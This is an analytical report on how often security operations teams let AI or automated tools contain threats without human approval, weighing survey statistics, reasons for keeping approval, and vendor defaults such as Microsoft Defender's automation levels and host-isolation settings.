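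SANS published two more surveys in the summer of 2026, which have more data on how many security teams use AI than on what those teams allow it to do.

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a survey of 444 people who work in monitoring or security operations. Asked whether AI or machine learning is "a defined part of your SOC operations," 36% said yes. Another 43% use these tools outside any defined workflow, and the two groups together make up the headline figure of 79% using AI. The remaining 21% prohibit the tools or are unsure.

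Crowley's published report gives no figures by response action. It also doesn't show how many SOCs let AI act, how many let it only recommend actions, and how many use it just to summarize alerts. Crowley describes analysts in the 43% group as turning to AI tools individually. An analyst who pastes an alert into a chatbot is using AI, but the chatbot can't isolate a computer if it isn't connected to the company's systems.

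The 36% is more relevant, since an organization would normally have to connect AI to its tools before the AI could act on them. Still, a defined workflow might consist of an AI that writes case notes. The sample size is also unclear. SANS ran the survey in two parts, and only about 150 people completed the second, which went deeper into technology. Crowley doesn't say which part contained the AI question, so the 36% could represent about 160 people or about 54.

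*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 39% of respondents use AI for automated incident response, the same share as for anomaly detection and behind only incident investigation (47%). All 536 respondents worked at organizations that were adopting AI or planned to, and 78% were already using it in their security strategy.

Bromiley doesn't give the wording behind the 39%, or say whether it is a share of all respondents or only of those using AI. If it is a share of those using AI, it would be about 30% of the whole sample. The phrase "automated incident response" is as broad as "phishing response" in the previous section, and it could include actions that require human approval.

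The second figure is 7%, the share of AI users who called their deployment "fully autonomous". SANS had asked, "How would you characterize your AI deployment maturity?" and offered five answers:

| Answer | Share of AI users |
|---|---|
| Experimental or pilot | 21% |
| Early production: deployed but not essential | 33% |
| Mature production: part of daily operations | 27% |
| Mission-critical: failure would have a massive impact | 11% |
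| Fully autonomous: runs with very little oversight | 7% |

These answers mix how much an organization depends on its AI with how much freedom the AI has. A SOC that can't work without its AI and also lets it act alone fits both of the last two rows, but could choose only one. A company whose AI isolates laptops without approval might instead have chosen "mature production", since the AI is part of its daily work. The share of organizations that let AI act alone on something is therefore probably higher than 7%.

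In another respect, the figure may be too high, because the question covers every use of AI in security. The most common tasks for generative AI in the survey were analyzing logs (56%), explaining threats (51%) and writing code (50%). An AI that sorts logs without supervision is autonomous in a sense, but it doesn't act on employees' accounts.

SANS surveyed 57 senior leaders separately. Almost all of those using AI chose one of the first four answers, so few if any can have chosen "fully autonomous". The group is small, but its answers contrast with those in Darktrace's survey, where executives reported more autonomy than anyone else.

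The 7% can be consistent with Prophet's survey, in which nobody granted full unsupervised autonomy, because "very little oversight" still allows for some. A team that checks a sample of the AI's decisions once a week could truthfully give both answers.

### Vendor surveys in the press

Several vendors released surveys in the second half of 2026 that reporters covered as evidence about automated defense. Only some of the survey questions are about response.

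The most relevant survey comes from Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company. Palmer (2026) reports in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* that 25% of security teams were actively using AI agents for defense, 20% were running a closed pilot, 35% were considering adoption within the next 12 to 24 months, and 20% had no plans.

Among teams using or piloting agents, the tasks included retrieving information, prioritizing alerts and blocking network addresses. Palmer gives no share for blocking and no sample size. Only 45% of teams had agents, so the share that let an agent block addresses can't be higher than that and is probably much lower. Blocking was also the most automated step in the 2019 SANS survey, so organizations may be starting AI agents with the action they were already used to automating.

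Flashpoint's 25% also shows why survey figures for "agentic" AI are hard to compare. About a year earlier, 67% of Darktrace's respondents said that their organization was using agentic AI in its security products. Use is unlikely to have fallen by more than half in a year when SANS recorded a sharp rise in AI use. The two groups probably understood the term differently, or Darktrace's respondents counted features that came with a product and that nobody had deliberately deployed.

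*Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 39% of respondents to a survey by Dropzone AI, another vendor of AI for SOCs, used AI in full production for tasks such as incident response and threat hunting, and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. Both figures happen to match the SANS figure. The first combines several tasks, so it doesn't show how many respondents used AI specifically for response.

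The second is easy to misread because "autonomous" describes how the AI reaches its conclusion and doesn't mean that the AI may act on it. An investigation gathers evidence and decides whether an alert is real. In the invoice example, an AI could trace the email, examine the attachment, find the thief's sign-in and conclude that the clerk's account was compromised, all without a person. It could then leave the account open until an analyst disabled it.

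*Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that 68% of threat detections need a person to resolve them, according to a survey by ExtraHop, which sells network monitoring. This is a share of detections, whereas the other figures are shares of organizations or respondents. The remaining 32% aren't necessarily attacks that software contained, because many may be false positives that it simply closed.

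The 68% is also hard to reconcile with ExtraHop's own *Is your AI security strategy falling short?*, which gives an average "level of manual intervention" of 45% across detection, triage, investigation and response. Both figures could be right if response is much more manual than detection. But Woollacott also reports that analysts spend 68% of their day on reactive work, while ExtraHop says they spend 44% on proactive work, which together exceed 100%. ExtraHop says the respondents were more than 1,800 leaders at director level or above, so they were presumably estimating how their staff spend the day. ExtraHop's 45% seems the safer figure to use, though it covers too many stages to be of much use for judging response alone.

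Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* reports that 32% of organizations allow automated remediation without human approval, according to Kai, a security vendor. This figure appears most comparable to Darktrace's 14%, but it is more than twice as high and covers a different kind of remediation.

SecurityInfoWatch's *AI-driven threats push CISOs toward machine-led security, Kai finds* shows that much of the survey is about vulnerability management. Remediation in this survey means repairing weaknesses, as it does in the Mondoo survey. A company might let software update its browsers overnight but still require a person to decide whether to cut a server off the network. The sample is also unusual because all 500 CISOs whom Wakefield Research questioned in June 2026 worked at private companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

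In Kai's results, permission varied with the task. The same CISOs allowed automated discovery of computers and other assets in 55% of cases and automated ranking of vulnerabilities in 49%, but automated remediation in only 32%. Remediation changes a system, while the other two tasks only produce information, so the lower figure is consistent with organizations being more careful about changes. The difference between tasks is clearer than in Torq's survey, where AI use was nearly the same for every task.

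### Why the headline figures can all be true

The five figures from Darktrace and SANS differ mainly in what respondents were asked, who the percentage covers and whether fixed rules count.

| Figure | Source | Percentage of whom | What it counts | Do fixed rules count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | Lemon, 2025 | All respondents, about 300 | "Partially" integrated automated response, with or without approval | Yes |
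| 39% | Bromiley, 2026 | Unclear: all 536 respondents, or only AI users | Use of AI for automated incident response, with or without approval | No |
| 14% | Darktrace, 2026 | All 1,540 respondents | AI that takes some remediation actions alone | No |
| 13% | Lemon, 2025 | All respondents, about 300 | "Fully" integrated automated response | Yes |
| 7% | Bromiley, 2026 | AI users, about 420 people | AI for any security task that runs with very little oversight | No |

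Suppose a company's mail system deletes known malicious messages under a fixed rule. An AI model investigates other alerts and, if it finds a compromised laptop, proposes isolating it. The software isolates the laptop after an analyst confirms.

If the company's security manager answered all of these surveys, she would probably say that automated response is "partially" integrated, putting her in the 66%. She could fairly say that the company uses AI for automated incident response, putting her in the 39%. She would choose "medium" in Darktrace's survey, because the AI needs approval. She would describe the deployment to SANS as "mature production", and she would not be in the 14% or the 7%.

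Now suppose the company lets the AI isolate office laptops at night without human approval. In Darktrace's survey, the manager's answer moves from "medium" to "high", which puts her in the 14%. Her other answers needn't change, because automated response is still only partly integrated, the company still uses AI for incident response, and the AI is still part of daily operations. Only one of the five figures would reflect this significant change in what the software may do.

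A second company has no AI but runs playbooks that quarantine files, isolate computers and disable accounts, all without approval. It belongs in Lemon's 13%. In Darktrace's survey it would answer "none", since AI plays no role, and if it had no plans for AI it wouldn't be in Bromiley's sample. Although 13% and 14% are close, they may describe largely different organizations, so neither figure confirms the other.

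The base matters most for the smallest figure, Bromiley's 7%, which is a share of the 78% of respondents who use AI. That is between 5% and 6% of all respondents, or about 30 people. A survey that also included organizations with no interest in AI would presumably find an even lower share.

Timing is probably a smaller factor. Darktrace collected its answers in late 2025, and active use of AI in security rose from 50% to 78% between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the SANS AI survey. The share of organizations that let AI take some actions alone may well be higher than 14% now.

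The most usable figures for that narrower question are Darktrace's 14%, roughly 17% of all respondents in Prophet's survey, and the 9% of Tines respondents whose AI could act on some decisions. A range of about one in ten to one in five seems reasonable, but all three companies sell security products, and each asked a slightly different question.

No survey here measures how many organizations let any tool, AI or rule-based, take at least one response action without approval. The share must be at least as high as for AI alone, and is probably much higher given how common playbooks are. Lemon's 79% isn't a reliable upper limit, because some of the 15% who answered "not at all" very likely have antivirus software that quarantines files by itself, but they don't think of it as automated response.

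## Reasons given for keeping human approval

Only 10% to 20% of organizations let AI carry out response actions alone. Most of the evidence about why the rest do not comes from surveys in which respondents choose concerns from a list. In a few interview studies, SOC staff explain their reasons at more length. Nearly all of this evidence concerns AI, although some of the same worries apply to fixed playbooks.

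### Wrong alerts

The simplest reason is that the tool may be mistaken. Bromiley reports that 63% of practitioners in the 2026 SANS AI survey saw significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45% in 2025. The main problems were false positives, trouble recognizing new kinds of attack, and hallucination (confident but false output).

Active use of AI rose from 50% to 78% over the same year, so more people were in a position to notice problems, and the rise in reported shortcomings doesn't show that the tools got worse. If the figures for AI use and shortcomings both cover all respondents, and only AI users reported shortcomings, the share of users reporting them fell from 90% to about 81%. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor who comments on the survey, likewise thinks teams are now using AI at a scale where they can see its faults.

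Respondents also estimated how often an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction over the past twelve months. About a third (32%) said never. About two-thirds said at least once: 23% said one to five times, 20% six to ten, 13% 11 to 20, and 9% more than 20. There is no matching count of how often the guidance was right, so these figures don't give an error rate. Five errors in a year could come from ten uses of the tool or from thousands.

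SANS then asked which AI decisions respondents were confident in without human involvement. They could choose several.

| Decision | Confident without human involvement |
|---|---|
| Classifying threats | 49% |
| Prioritizing vulnerabilities | 40% |
| Incident response | 37% |
| Sorting alerts by urgency | 37% |
| Confirming a real threat | 30% |
| Detecting unusual behavior | 29% |

Containment depends more on confirming that a threat is real than on classifying it. If the AI detects a real intruder but misidentifies the type of attack, the SOC's response may be poorly matched to the attack, but it is still directed at a real threat. If the AI confirms an attack that never happened, the SOC isolates a healthy computer for no security benefit.

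Confirmation is also hard because most alerts are harmless. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 94.1% of AI-related alerts were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. Suppose a tool judges 1,000 such alerts and gets 95% of both kinds right. It would confirm about 55 of the 58 genuine risks, but also about 47 harmless alerts. If it isolated a computer each time it confirmed an alert, nearly half of the isolations would affect healthy computers. To reach 99% precision, the threshold Microsoft sets for its automatic isolation, the tool could wrongly confirm only about one harmless alert in 1,700. Other categories may contain a higher share of real attacks, which would make that precision easier to reach.

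More respondents trusted AI with incident response (37%) than with confirming a threat (30%), although the response depends on the confirmation. Some may have pictured an analyst confirming the attack and the software then responding without further approval. Human approval would then apply to the verdict instead of the action. Others may have taken "incident response" to mean the paperwork.

The usual answer to these concerns is to measure the tool and let it act only where it has proved reliable, but few teams seem ready to do this. Only 37% of respondents track precision, 25% track recall (the share of real threats that the AI catches), and 17% track the false positive rate. The 41% who run AI alongside older systems and compare the results could get these figures from that comparison. A team that measures none of this can't tell whether its caution is justified and will have no evidence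 for relaxing it later.

### Opaque decisions

In 2025, the hardest part of adopting AI was connecting it to existing systems. By 2026, respondents to the SANS survey were more concerned about transparency and trust in AI decisions (40%), how well vendors' AI works (38%) and hallucination (34%). Senior leaders, whom SANS surveyed separately, most often cited how well vendors' AI works and how vendors handle data (42% each), while 33% cited transparency.

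Transparency matters to the person who approves an action. If a tool proposes disabling an account without explaining why, the analyst must either accept the proposal without checking it or repeat the investigation, which uses up the time the tool was supposed to save. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a working SOC, includes an interview with an analyst who wanted to see how the assistant had reached its conclusion before trusting it more. In Torq's survey, 46% of respondents said full transparency would build their confidence in AI, while 29% said the same of human-in-the-loop controls.

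The strongest figure comes from the Darktrace survey, in which 74% of respondents said they were limiting what AI may do in their SOC until explainability improves. But 89% said they already had good visibility into the reasoning behind AI outputs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 63% said both. They may be able to see why the AI flagged a sign-in but not why it disabled the account. Explainability may also be an easy reason to agree with, and some respondents might find another reason to limit AI if explainability improved.

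Vendors reply by recording the AI's reasoning. Torq, for example, sells a product that shows analysts a timeline of the reasoning behind each action. This helps only if the explanation reliably indicates whether the AI is right. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners about large language models (LLMs). One engineer observed that an LLM can argue persuasively for a wrong answer, and an analyst warned that its source citations are not always reliable. A persuasive explanation could therefore make an approver more willing to confirm a mistake.

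Opacity can't be a sufficient reason for keeping human approval, either. Organizations have let antivirus software quarantine files for decades, though few administrators could explain how it reaches a particular verdict. Organizations presumably accept this because the software has a track record and a wrongly quarantined file is usually a small problem.

### Disruption when the tool is right

Even a perfectly accurate and transparent tool could not determine from the evidence of an intrusion alone whether a response is worth the disruption. For example, if an intruder is using the payment service account described in the Tines article in Cybersecurity Dive, disabling it might also stop customers from paying. Whether that is acceptable depends on which processes use the account, who owns the service, and how much lost business the company will tolerate.

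Ignoring other considerations, disabling the account immediately makes sense only if the probability that it is compromised, multiplied by the loss avoided by not waiting for approval, is greater than the cost of the disruption. Suppose acting immediately would avoid a $50,000 loss but cause $100,000 of disruption. The company then shouldn't disable the account immediately even if it is certain of the intrusion, and should look for a narrower action, such as blocking the intruder's network address. If the same alert concerned the clerk's laptop, with the same $50,000 at stake but only $100 of lost work from isolating it, isolation would make sense at any probability above 0.2%. Better detection therefore wouldn't change the decision about the payment account and would rarely change the one about the laptop.

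The SOC may also lack the authority to interrupt the payment service, even if the sums support doing so, because it probably doesn't own the service. Tines says that security teams and service owners should agree beforehand on when immediate containment is allowed and what happens if the evidence is incomplete. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents in general. It defines the allowed level of autonomy by how much accountability an organization is willing to assume, separately from what the agent can do.

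One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that wrongly isolating a critical server or blocking a legitimate partner's domain disrupts business. In that manager's SOC, an LLM kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. If it had been allowed to act, it might have stopped the backups.

An attacker could also cause the disruption on purpose. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a SANS research paper, examines how attackers could manipulate automated response into disrupting a company's operations, and calls for safeguards that consider an account's privileges. If faking suspicious activity on the payment account gets it disabled, an attacker doesn't need to break into it. More generally, Daniel Kennedy, an analyst at S&P Global (2026), worries that a hallucination could now lead to a destructive action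 in a live system.

An alternative to adding approvals is to choose less disruptive actions. *Zero Trust-Enabled Adaptive Incident Response using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI system for responding to attacks, and SOC practitioners reviewed its results in a written survey and a 30-minute discussion. They strongly agreed that its advantage came from frequent low-impact actions rather than stronger blocking. One of them said that a common response in large networks is to withdraw trust from accounts, especially secondary administrator accounts, because this has the least impact on the network and other accounts can take over. This is the opinion of a few people, but it suggests that acting on an account isn't always the riskier choice.

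### Accountability, audit and missing rules

Human approval makes it clearer who decided on an action than when software acts alone. One CISO interviewed by Thurner and colleagues asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the CISO or the vendor would be responsible for an LLM's mistake, and doubted that a customer hit by ransomware would accept the technology as an excuse.

BetaNews' *Security teams want automation but 96 percent face problems implementing it* reports that lack of accountability and incorrect decisions were among the top three concerns about AI in a ThreatQuotient survey of 750 security professionals. SecurityInfoWatch's *Arctic Wolf Report Highlights Growing Trust Gap as AI Adoption Accelerates* also lists accountability as a factor slowing the adoption of AI agents. Neither article gives a percentage for accountability.

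Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) presents accountability as a question that executives are starting to ask. It draws on a survey of 500 security professionals that Rapid7, a security vendor, commissioned from the research firm Omdia. Only 3% of the respondents, about 15 people, were threat hunters or incident responders. Executives were 1.6 times more likely than operational managers to be highly concerned about how AI vendors handle their organization's security data. A separate Rapid7 page gives the same ratio for concern about "AI governance", which is much broader. The narrower wording is probably safer to rely on, but concern about data handling has little to do with who is accountable when a server is wrongly isolated.

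Tines lists audit explainability, resourcing and compliance as barriers to giving AI more autonomy, but doesn't say how many respondents chose each. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 35% of respondents to the larger *Voice of Security* survey named security and compliance concerns as a barrier to effective automation, making it the most commonly named barrier. However, 88% of Darktrace's respondents were confident they could explain AI outputs to business leaders and regulators. Explaining an output may be easier than proving, months later, what the software did and who allowed it.

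Vendors respond to concerns about accountability by offering permanent logs. Torq's product, for instance, keeps a record of every AI decision and action that nobody can edit. With such a record, software might be easier to audit than an analyst who no longer remembers why they approved an action. But a log doesn't establish who is responsible or what the law requires. The European practitioners in the interviews disagreed about the legal requirements. One analyst believed there were no regulations at all, while an engineer considered them "showstoppers", particularly for automation.

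Many organizations are also still writing their rules for AI security tools. Cyware (2026), a security vendor, surveyed more than 100 people at the RSA Conference. It found that 77% preferred AI tools that prioritize analyst oversight over fully independent action, and that 32% had clearly defined guardrails or governance policies for AI security tools. Vandenberg (2026) reports in *What Security Professionals at RSAC2026 Told Us About AI and Threat Intelligence* that another 56% were developing them. Cyware adds the 32% and 56% together to get 88%, which readers could easily mistake for the share who want human oversight.

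An analyst can provide oversight without approving every action, for example by monitoring completed actions with the ability to reverse any of them. Torq's finding that only 3% of leaders want human approval on everything is therefore compatible with Cyware's 77%.

Still, the lack of rules probably leads to more approvals. If nobody has decided whether software may isolate a server, someone has to decide each time. The obvious remedy is to write the rules. Half of the organizations in the *Voice of Security* survey already had an active AI policy, but that would include policies about what employees may type into a chatbot, which wouldn't help an analyst decide about the payment account.

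### Concerns that approval does not address

Some of the most common concerns about AI are poor reasons for requiring approval before containment. Torq's *AI Security and Trust* lists data privacy (45%) as the top factor reducing security leaders' trust in AI, followed by missed threats (40%), data governance (37%) and "black-box AI" (32%). Torq's highlights list false positives fourth instead, so the order below the top three is uncertain.

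Only concerns about wrong, unexplained or disruptive actions are a direct reason to require human approval before the software acts. Approval doesn't protect data privacy, because the AI has already read the data by the time someone approves an isolation. It also doesn't catch missed threats, because the tool proposes no action for an attack it hasn't detected. Analysts would have to review the alerts the AI dismisses to find those attacks.

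In the Torq survey, the most common problem with using AI for response was lack of trust (33%), while for triage it was the amount of human review needed (34%). The response result is more relevant to approval, but "lack of trust" could mean almost any of the reasons above.

Worry about missed attacks can nevertheless indirectly lead organizations to require more approvals. Most of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed thought that LLMs should lean toward false positives, with people making the final check. This is sensible if the AI only raises alerts. If it can also isolate computers, the same tuning causes more unnecessary isolations, so an organization that wants a more sensitive tool has more reason to require human approval before the tool acts.

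### What SOC staff say in interviews

Thurner and colleagues interviewed analysts, engineers, managers, CISOs and red teamers (who attack their own organization to test it) at 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. Like the survey respondents, these practitioners raised concerns about reliability, explainability and accountability, but they attributed these problems to different causes.

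About half of the participants attributed wrong outputs to missing context about the company's systems, customers or business priorities, and some blamed the SOC for not supplying it. Missing context isn't among the top concerns in the SANS or Torq lists, but 49% of respondents in the Arctic Wolf survey chose "lack of human intuition", which may be a vaguer description of the same thing. Missing context links two reasons that surveys treat separately, since a model without it can mistake a backup for theft and also fail to account for the harm of stopping the backup.

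Participants rated the impact of data leakage as high, but almost all considered it easy to reduce by running the model on the organization's own machines. Many hadn't done this, however, and 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud models in their SOC. Data leakage may top Torq's list because it is a general worry about AI rather than what stops people from automating a particular action.

Two analysts disagreed about automatically disabling accounts. One considered automated actions too risky. The other thought delay was more dangerous, and that accidentally locking an account was "not a big deal" because an administrator could unlock it the next day. A survey would probably have put them in opposite groups but would not have shown whether they had the same accounts in mind.

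Managers in the study also stressed the value of automation, while analysts stressed checking the results. The CISOs argued that the number of alerts makes automation essential. Digitalisation World's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners* reports a similar split, in which 71% of executives but only 22% of analysts said AI had raised productivity. Analysts deal with the tool's mistakes, which may explain some of the gap. The study's interviews weren't designed to compare roles, though, and the analyst who was relaxed about locked accounts doesn't fit the pattern.

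Other answers may reflect how the researchers asked. Participants first named their own concerns, then rated five risks the researchers presented, including hallucination and over-reliance. Over-reliance received the highest ratings, but some participants might not have raised it unprompted.

Two other studies suggest that experience with automation can make people more or less comfortable with it. In one, *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (2022), analysts wanted automation more than any other feature before they tried the products, but afterward worried about having too much of it. One analyst wanted a second check before the software closed a ticket. Although closing a ticket doesn't disrupt anyone's work, closing one by mistake can hide an attack.

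By contrast, *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes simulated attacks in which analysts first checked an AI assistant's verdicts, then allowed it more autonomous actions as they came to trust it. They also reversed unintended blocks. Response times fell by more than 60%. However, a wrong block in a simulation loses no sales, so the analysts had less reason to be cautious.

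### The case for acting without approval

The main argument against requiring human approval is that it takes too long. Vandenberg writes that the time between an attacker's first access and the handover of that access has fallen to as little as 22 seconds. No analyst could read an alert, understand it and approve an isolation in that time.

The figure is a weak basis for policy, though, because Vandenberg gives no source for it and "as little as" suggests an extreme case. It also measures a handover, after which the new attacker might start work immediately or wait for days. A more relevant measure for host isolation is breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and first move to another computer, because isolation is most useful before that move. If breakout takes half an hour and an analyst answers within five minutes, waiting for approval does little harm. The argument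 is strongest for hours when no analyst is on duty, because the same attack could then go unanswered until morning, giving the attacker hours to spread.

The number of alerts makes the delay worse. In a Ponemon Institute survey of 649 practitioners, commissioned by the AI vendor Crogl and reported by CIO Dive, organizations received an average of 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them, leaving about 2,700 uninvestigated. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) puts the figure at more than 3,000 alerts a day and notes that two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep up. If an approval request joins such a backlog, the effect may be the same as switching the action off.

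But few of those alerts call for containment, and AI could clear much of the backlog by investigating them, even if it isn't allowed to change anything. Analysts would then have more time for the approvals that remain. In the Ponemon survey, 52% of respondents called human analysts the most effective last line of defense, while 44% chose AI alone.

Tines' *CISO perspectives*, an older survey, found that 74% of CISOs thought the benefits of faster AI decisions outweighed the risks, while 25% worried that incorrect decisions could slow detection or lead the AI to contain harmless activity. Later surveys found far less support for autonomous action, perhaps because CISOs can agree that speed is valuable without committing to a particular automation setting.

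Another argument is that people can correct many mistakes afterwards. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, which includes how hard it is to undo in practice but not who authorized it. Whether a person must approve the action is a separate design choice. An organization could therefore let software take reversible actions immediately and have analysts review them afterwards.

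This works only if someone notices the mistake. A clerk who can't sign in will call the help desk within minutes, but an employee who never saw a purged email can't report it missing. And as with the isolated order server, undoing an action doesn't recover what the company lost in the meantime.

Approval may also be a weaker safeguard than it looks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners supervise AI assistants, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference. A SOC manager in the interviews said that people begin to skip reviews once a tool has worked well for a while, and the LLM gradually makes more of the decisions without anyone noticing. In the Omdia survey, 41% worried about over-reliance. If analysts approve everything, the approval step slows the response without checking it. Organizations would do better to ask for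 fewer approvals and reserve them for cases that need thought.

### Disruption, reversibility or distrust of AI

If general distrust of AI were the main reason for keeping human approval, people would probably require it for nearly every action and relax when a fixed rule replaces the AI. There is some distrust. Security MEA's *Only 11% Trust AI For Mission-Critical Tasks* reports that 11% of respondents to a 2025 survey by the software company Splunk trust AI completely for such tasks, but few people would say they trust even an experienced colleague completely.

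Other answers are hard to reconcile with a general distrust of AI. In the Arctic Wolf survey, 72% of respondents thought AI was better than humans at identifying threats. In the Torq survey, 72% were comfortable with fully autonomous AI handling incidents of medium severity or lower. Caution about automation also predates current AI tools. Respondents to the 2019 SANS survey still did most response steps by hand, and Trend Micro's advice to require manual approval for disabling accounts applies whether or not AI is involved.

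The ease of undoing an action does not fully explain why organizations keep human approval. An administrator can release an isolated server about as easily as an isolated laptop, and can re-enable a payment account as easily as a clerk's, so ease of reversal alone gives organizations no reason to treat them differently. Yet vendors and government guidance both tell organizations to take account of what a machine does.

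The actions differ in how much harm they do while in effect. This would explain why antivirus software is allowed to quarantine files, why the practitioner quoted above favors restricting secondary administrator accounts, and why one analyst is unconcerned about a locked account while Tines warns against disabling another. It would also explain Torq's dividing line. Many leaders seem to automate responses to low-severity incidents first, even though delay does the most harm in high-severity ones, probably because serious incidents tend to involve important systems.

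In the SANS survey, people were much more confident in AI for classifying threats (49%) than for confirming them (30%). Neither task changes any system, so the gap seems to reflect doubt about a particular judgment rather than concern about disruption. Such doubt matters more for some actions than for others. In the earlier calculation, immediate action is worthwhile only if the AI's probability of being right is at least *D*/*L*. Almost any tool is accurate enough for the clerk's laptop, and none is accurate enough for the payment account. If the disruption would cost $40,000 and immediate action would save $50,000, the tool needs at least an 80% chance of being right, and people who disagree about how far to trust it will reasonably disagree about whether it should need approval first.

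## Vendor disclosures of defaults, opt-in rates and usage

Survey respondents may misremember a setting or never have known it, but a vendor's systems usually store what each customer has switched on and often log every action that runs. Vendors describe these settings in detail, and a few publish counts of the cases or incidents their products handle, but the share of customers using each setting is much harder to find.

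### How Microsoft grades automation

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, an EDR product, has one of the more detailed scales of automation levels. After an alert, the software investigates the computer and gives each suspect item one of three verdicts: malicious, suspicious or no threat found. For a malicious item, it creates a remediation action, such as quarantining a file or stopping a service. The automation level determines whether the action runs immediately or waits for a person's approval.

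Microsoft lists five automation levels, and the middle three differ only in which folders they cover. Suppose the attachment on the clerk's laptop has copied itself to three places, and ordinary antivirus protection has missed all the copies.

| Automation level | Copy in a temporary folder | Copy among her documents | Copy in the Windows folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Acts at once | Acts at once | Acts at once |
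| Semi: approval for core folders | Acts at once | Acts at once | Waits |
| Semi: approval for non-temporary folders | Acts at once | Waits | Waits |
| Semi: approval for all folders | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| No automated response | No investigation | No investigation | No investigation |

The scale roughly follows the harm a mistake could do. Few people depend on a program in a temporary folder, but removing the wrong file from the Windows folder could stop the computer from working.

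Microsoft treats an action that needs approval as rejected if nobody responds within seven days. Everywan's *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells managed EDR, points out that some customers may have spent years receiving proposals that nobody read. For such a customer, the action is effectively disabled even though it is configured to require human approval.

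Even with full automation, Microsoft requires approval before an investigation spreads to other devices if the software finds the same threat on ten or more of them.

These levels mainly govern what happens to files, programs and services. Attack disruption, the Microsoft feature that contains an attack in progress, can also act on accounts and whole computers. Microsoft says the feature's containment of compromised users is on by default. Outside attack disruption, Defender's response actions change an account only when an authorized analyst starts them, according to Microsoft's *Unified response actions across identity accounts*.

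Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how a customer can exempt users, network addresses or groups of devices. Administrators exempt device groups using the same five automation levels. A company that sets its servers to "no automated response" to keep attack disruption from cutting them off therefore also loses automated investigation on those servers. A count of servers at that level wouldn't show which feature the company objected to.

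Turning attack disruption off takes more effort than exempting one account, which an administrator can do in a few clicks. The customer has to open a support case with the subject "Attack disruption opt-out" and briefly explain the decision. After opting out, the customer still receives the alerts, but the software takes no automated action. A customer with mild doubts will therefore probably add exemptions rather than opt out.

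Approval requirements can also be set in a different product. ServiceNow's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Default Settings* describes an approval setting for isolating a computer, or releasing it from isolation, through ServiceNow's software. A customer could have full automation in Defender and still require a manager's consent for any isolation an analyst requests through ServiceNow, so neither vendor's settings alone would show the company's whole policy.

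### The September 2026 change

Microsoft has since announced, in *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026), that from early September automated investigation on computers would no longer run as a separate process. Detection and response now run inside the always-on antivirus protection, and analysts can no longer start an automated investigation manually. The email product keeps its own version of automated investigation.

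In the notice, Microsoft doesn't mention the five levels or explain what happens to actions awaiting approval. On August 31, the day before the change, Everywan found that Microsoft's documentation still listed the same levels and defaults beside the retirement notice. The levels may still apply to any actions the antivirus software proposes, or they may now control less than they did. Microsoft says it aims to spare customers work by automating detection and response, which suggests that the level customers choose will matter less over time.

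The change also complicates any count based on activity records. Automated investigations no longer appear as a distinct type, so a company that tracked them would see the number fall to zero, although Microsoft says the protection remains. Playbooks that start such an investigation stop working, and Everywan warns that they could fail without anyone noticing, so the company might keep reporting that it has automated that step.

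### What new customers get

Microsoft originally had customers approve every remediation action. It switched the default to full automation for tenants (customers' separate areas of Microsoft's cloud) created on or after August 16, 2020. *Automation defaults are changing*, a post by Microsoft employee israelcohen (2021), announced that existing customers who had signed up for preview features would move to full automation in February 2021. The post cited more accurate malware detection and a new option to undo actions.

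The switch did not change any level that a customer had set for a group of devices. But two companies that have never changed the setting can be at opposite levels because one joined in July 2020 and the other in September. In a survey, the newer customer's greater automation could be mistaken for the choice of a bolder security team.

Defender for Business, a related product, applies full automation to every device and doesn't let customers change the level, so they in effect accept automatic remediation when they buy it.

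For email, by contrast, Microsoft leaves automatic purging off by default, and customers have to opt in for each type of message cluster. When Microsoft extended the feature to another type, it again told administrators they would have to switch it on (*Auto-remediation of malicious similarity clusters in AIR*, 2025). Microsoft adds that clusters of more than 10,000 messages always wait for review, whatever the customer has chosen.

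Microsoft quarantines files and contains accounts by default, but asks for approval before it removes email clusters. This is some evidence against the common assumption that email is among the first things organizations automate. One possible reason is that a wrong verdict on a cluster could remove a genuine message from thousands of mailboxes, while a wrong verdict on a file may affect one laptop. The 10,000-message limit is consistent with that explanation. However, the setting covers only removals that follow an automated investigation, and customers that leave it off may have other filters that remove messages after delivery.

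Vendors also set different defaults for host isolation. ThreatDown turns automatic isolation on for new accounts and is gradually extending it to existing ones that already use certain related settings. Blumira leaves it off until an administrator enables it. Elastic has customers add it to individual detection rules, and its *Isolate a host* warns that isolation could block critical business processes. In Huntress' *Enable host isolation*, a product manager announces that the company has opted in every account that didn't explicitly refuse during the beta.

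| Product | Starting position for automatic isolation | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| ThreatDown | On for new accounts | Suspicious activity of critical severity |
| Blumira | Off | A supported detection rule fires on a computer running Blumira's agent |
| Elastic | Off until the customer adds it to a rule | That rule fires |
| Huntress | On unless the account opted out during the beta | Huntress's team reports a malware incident |

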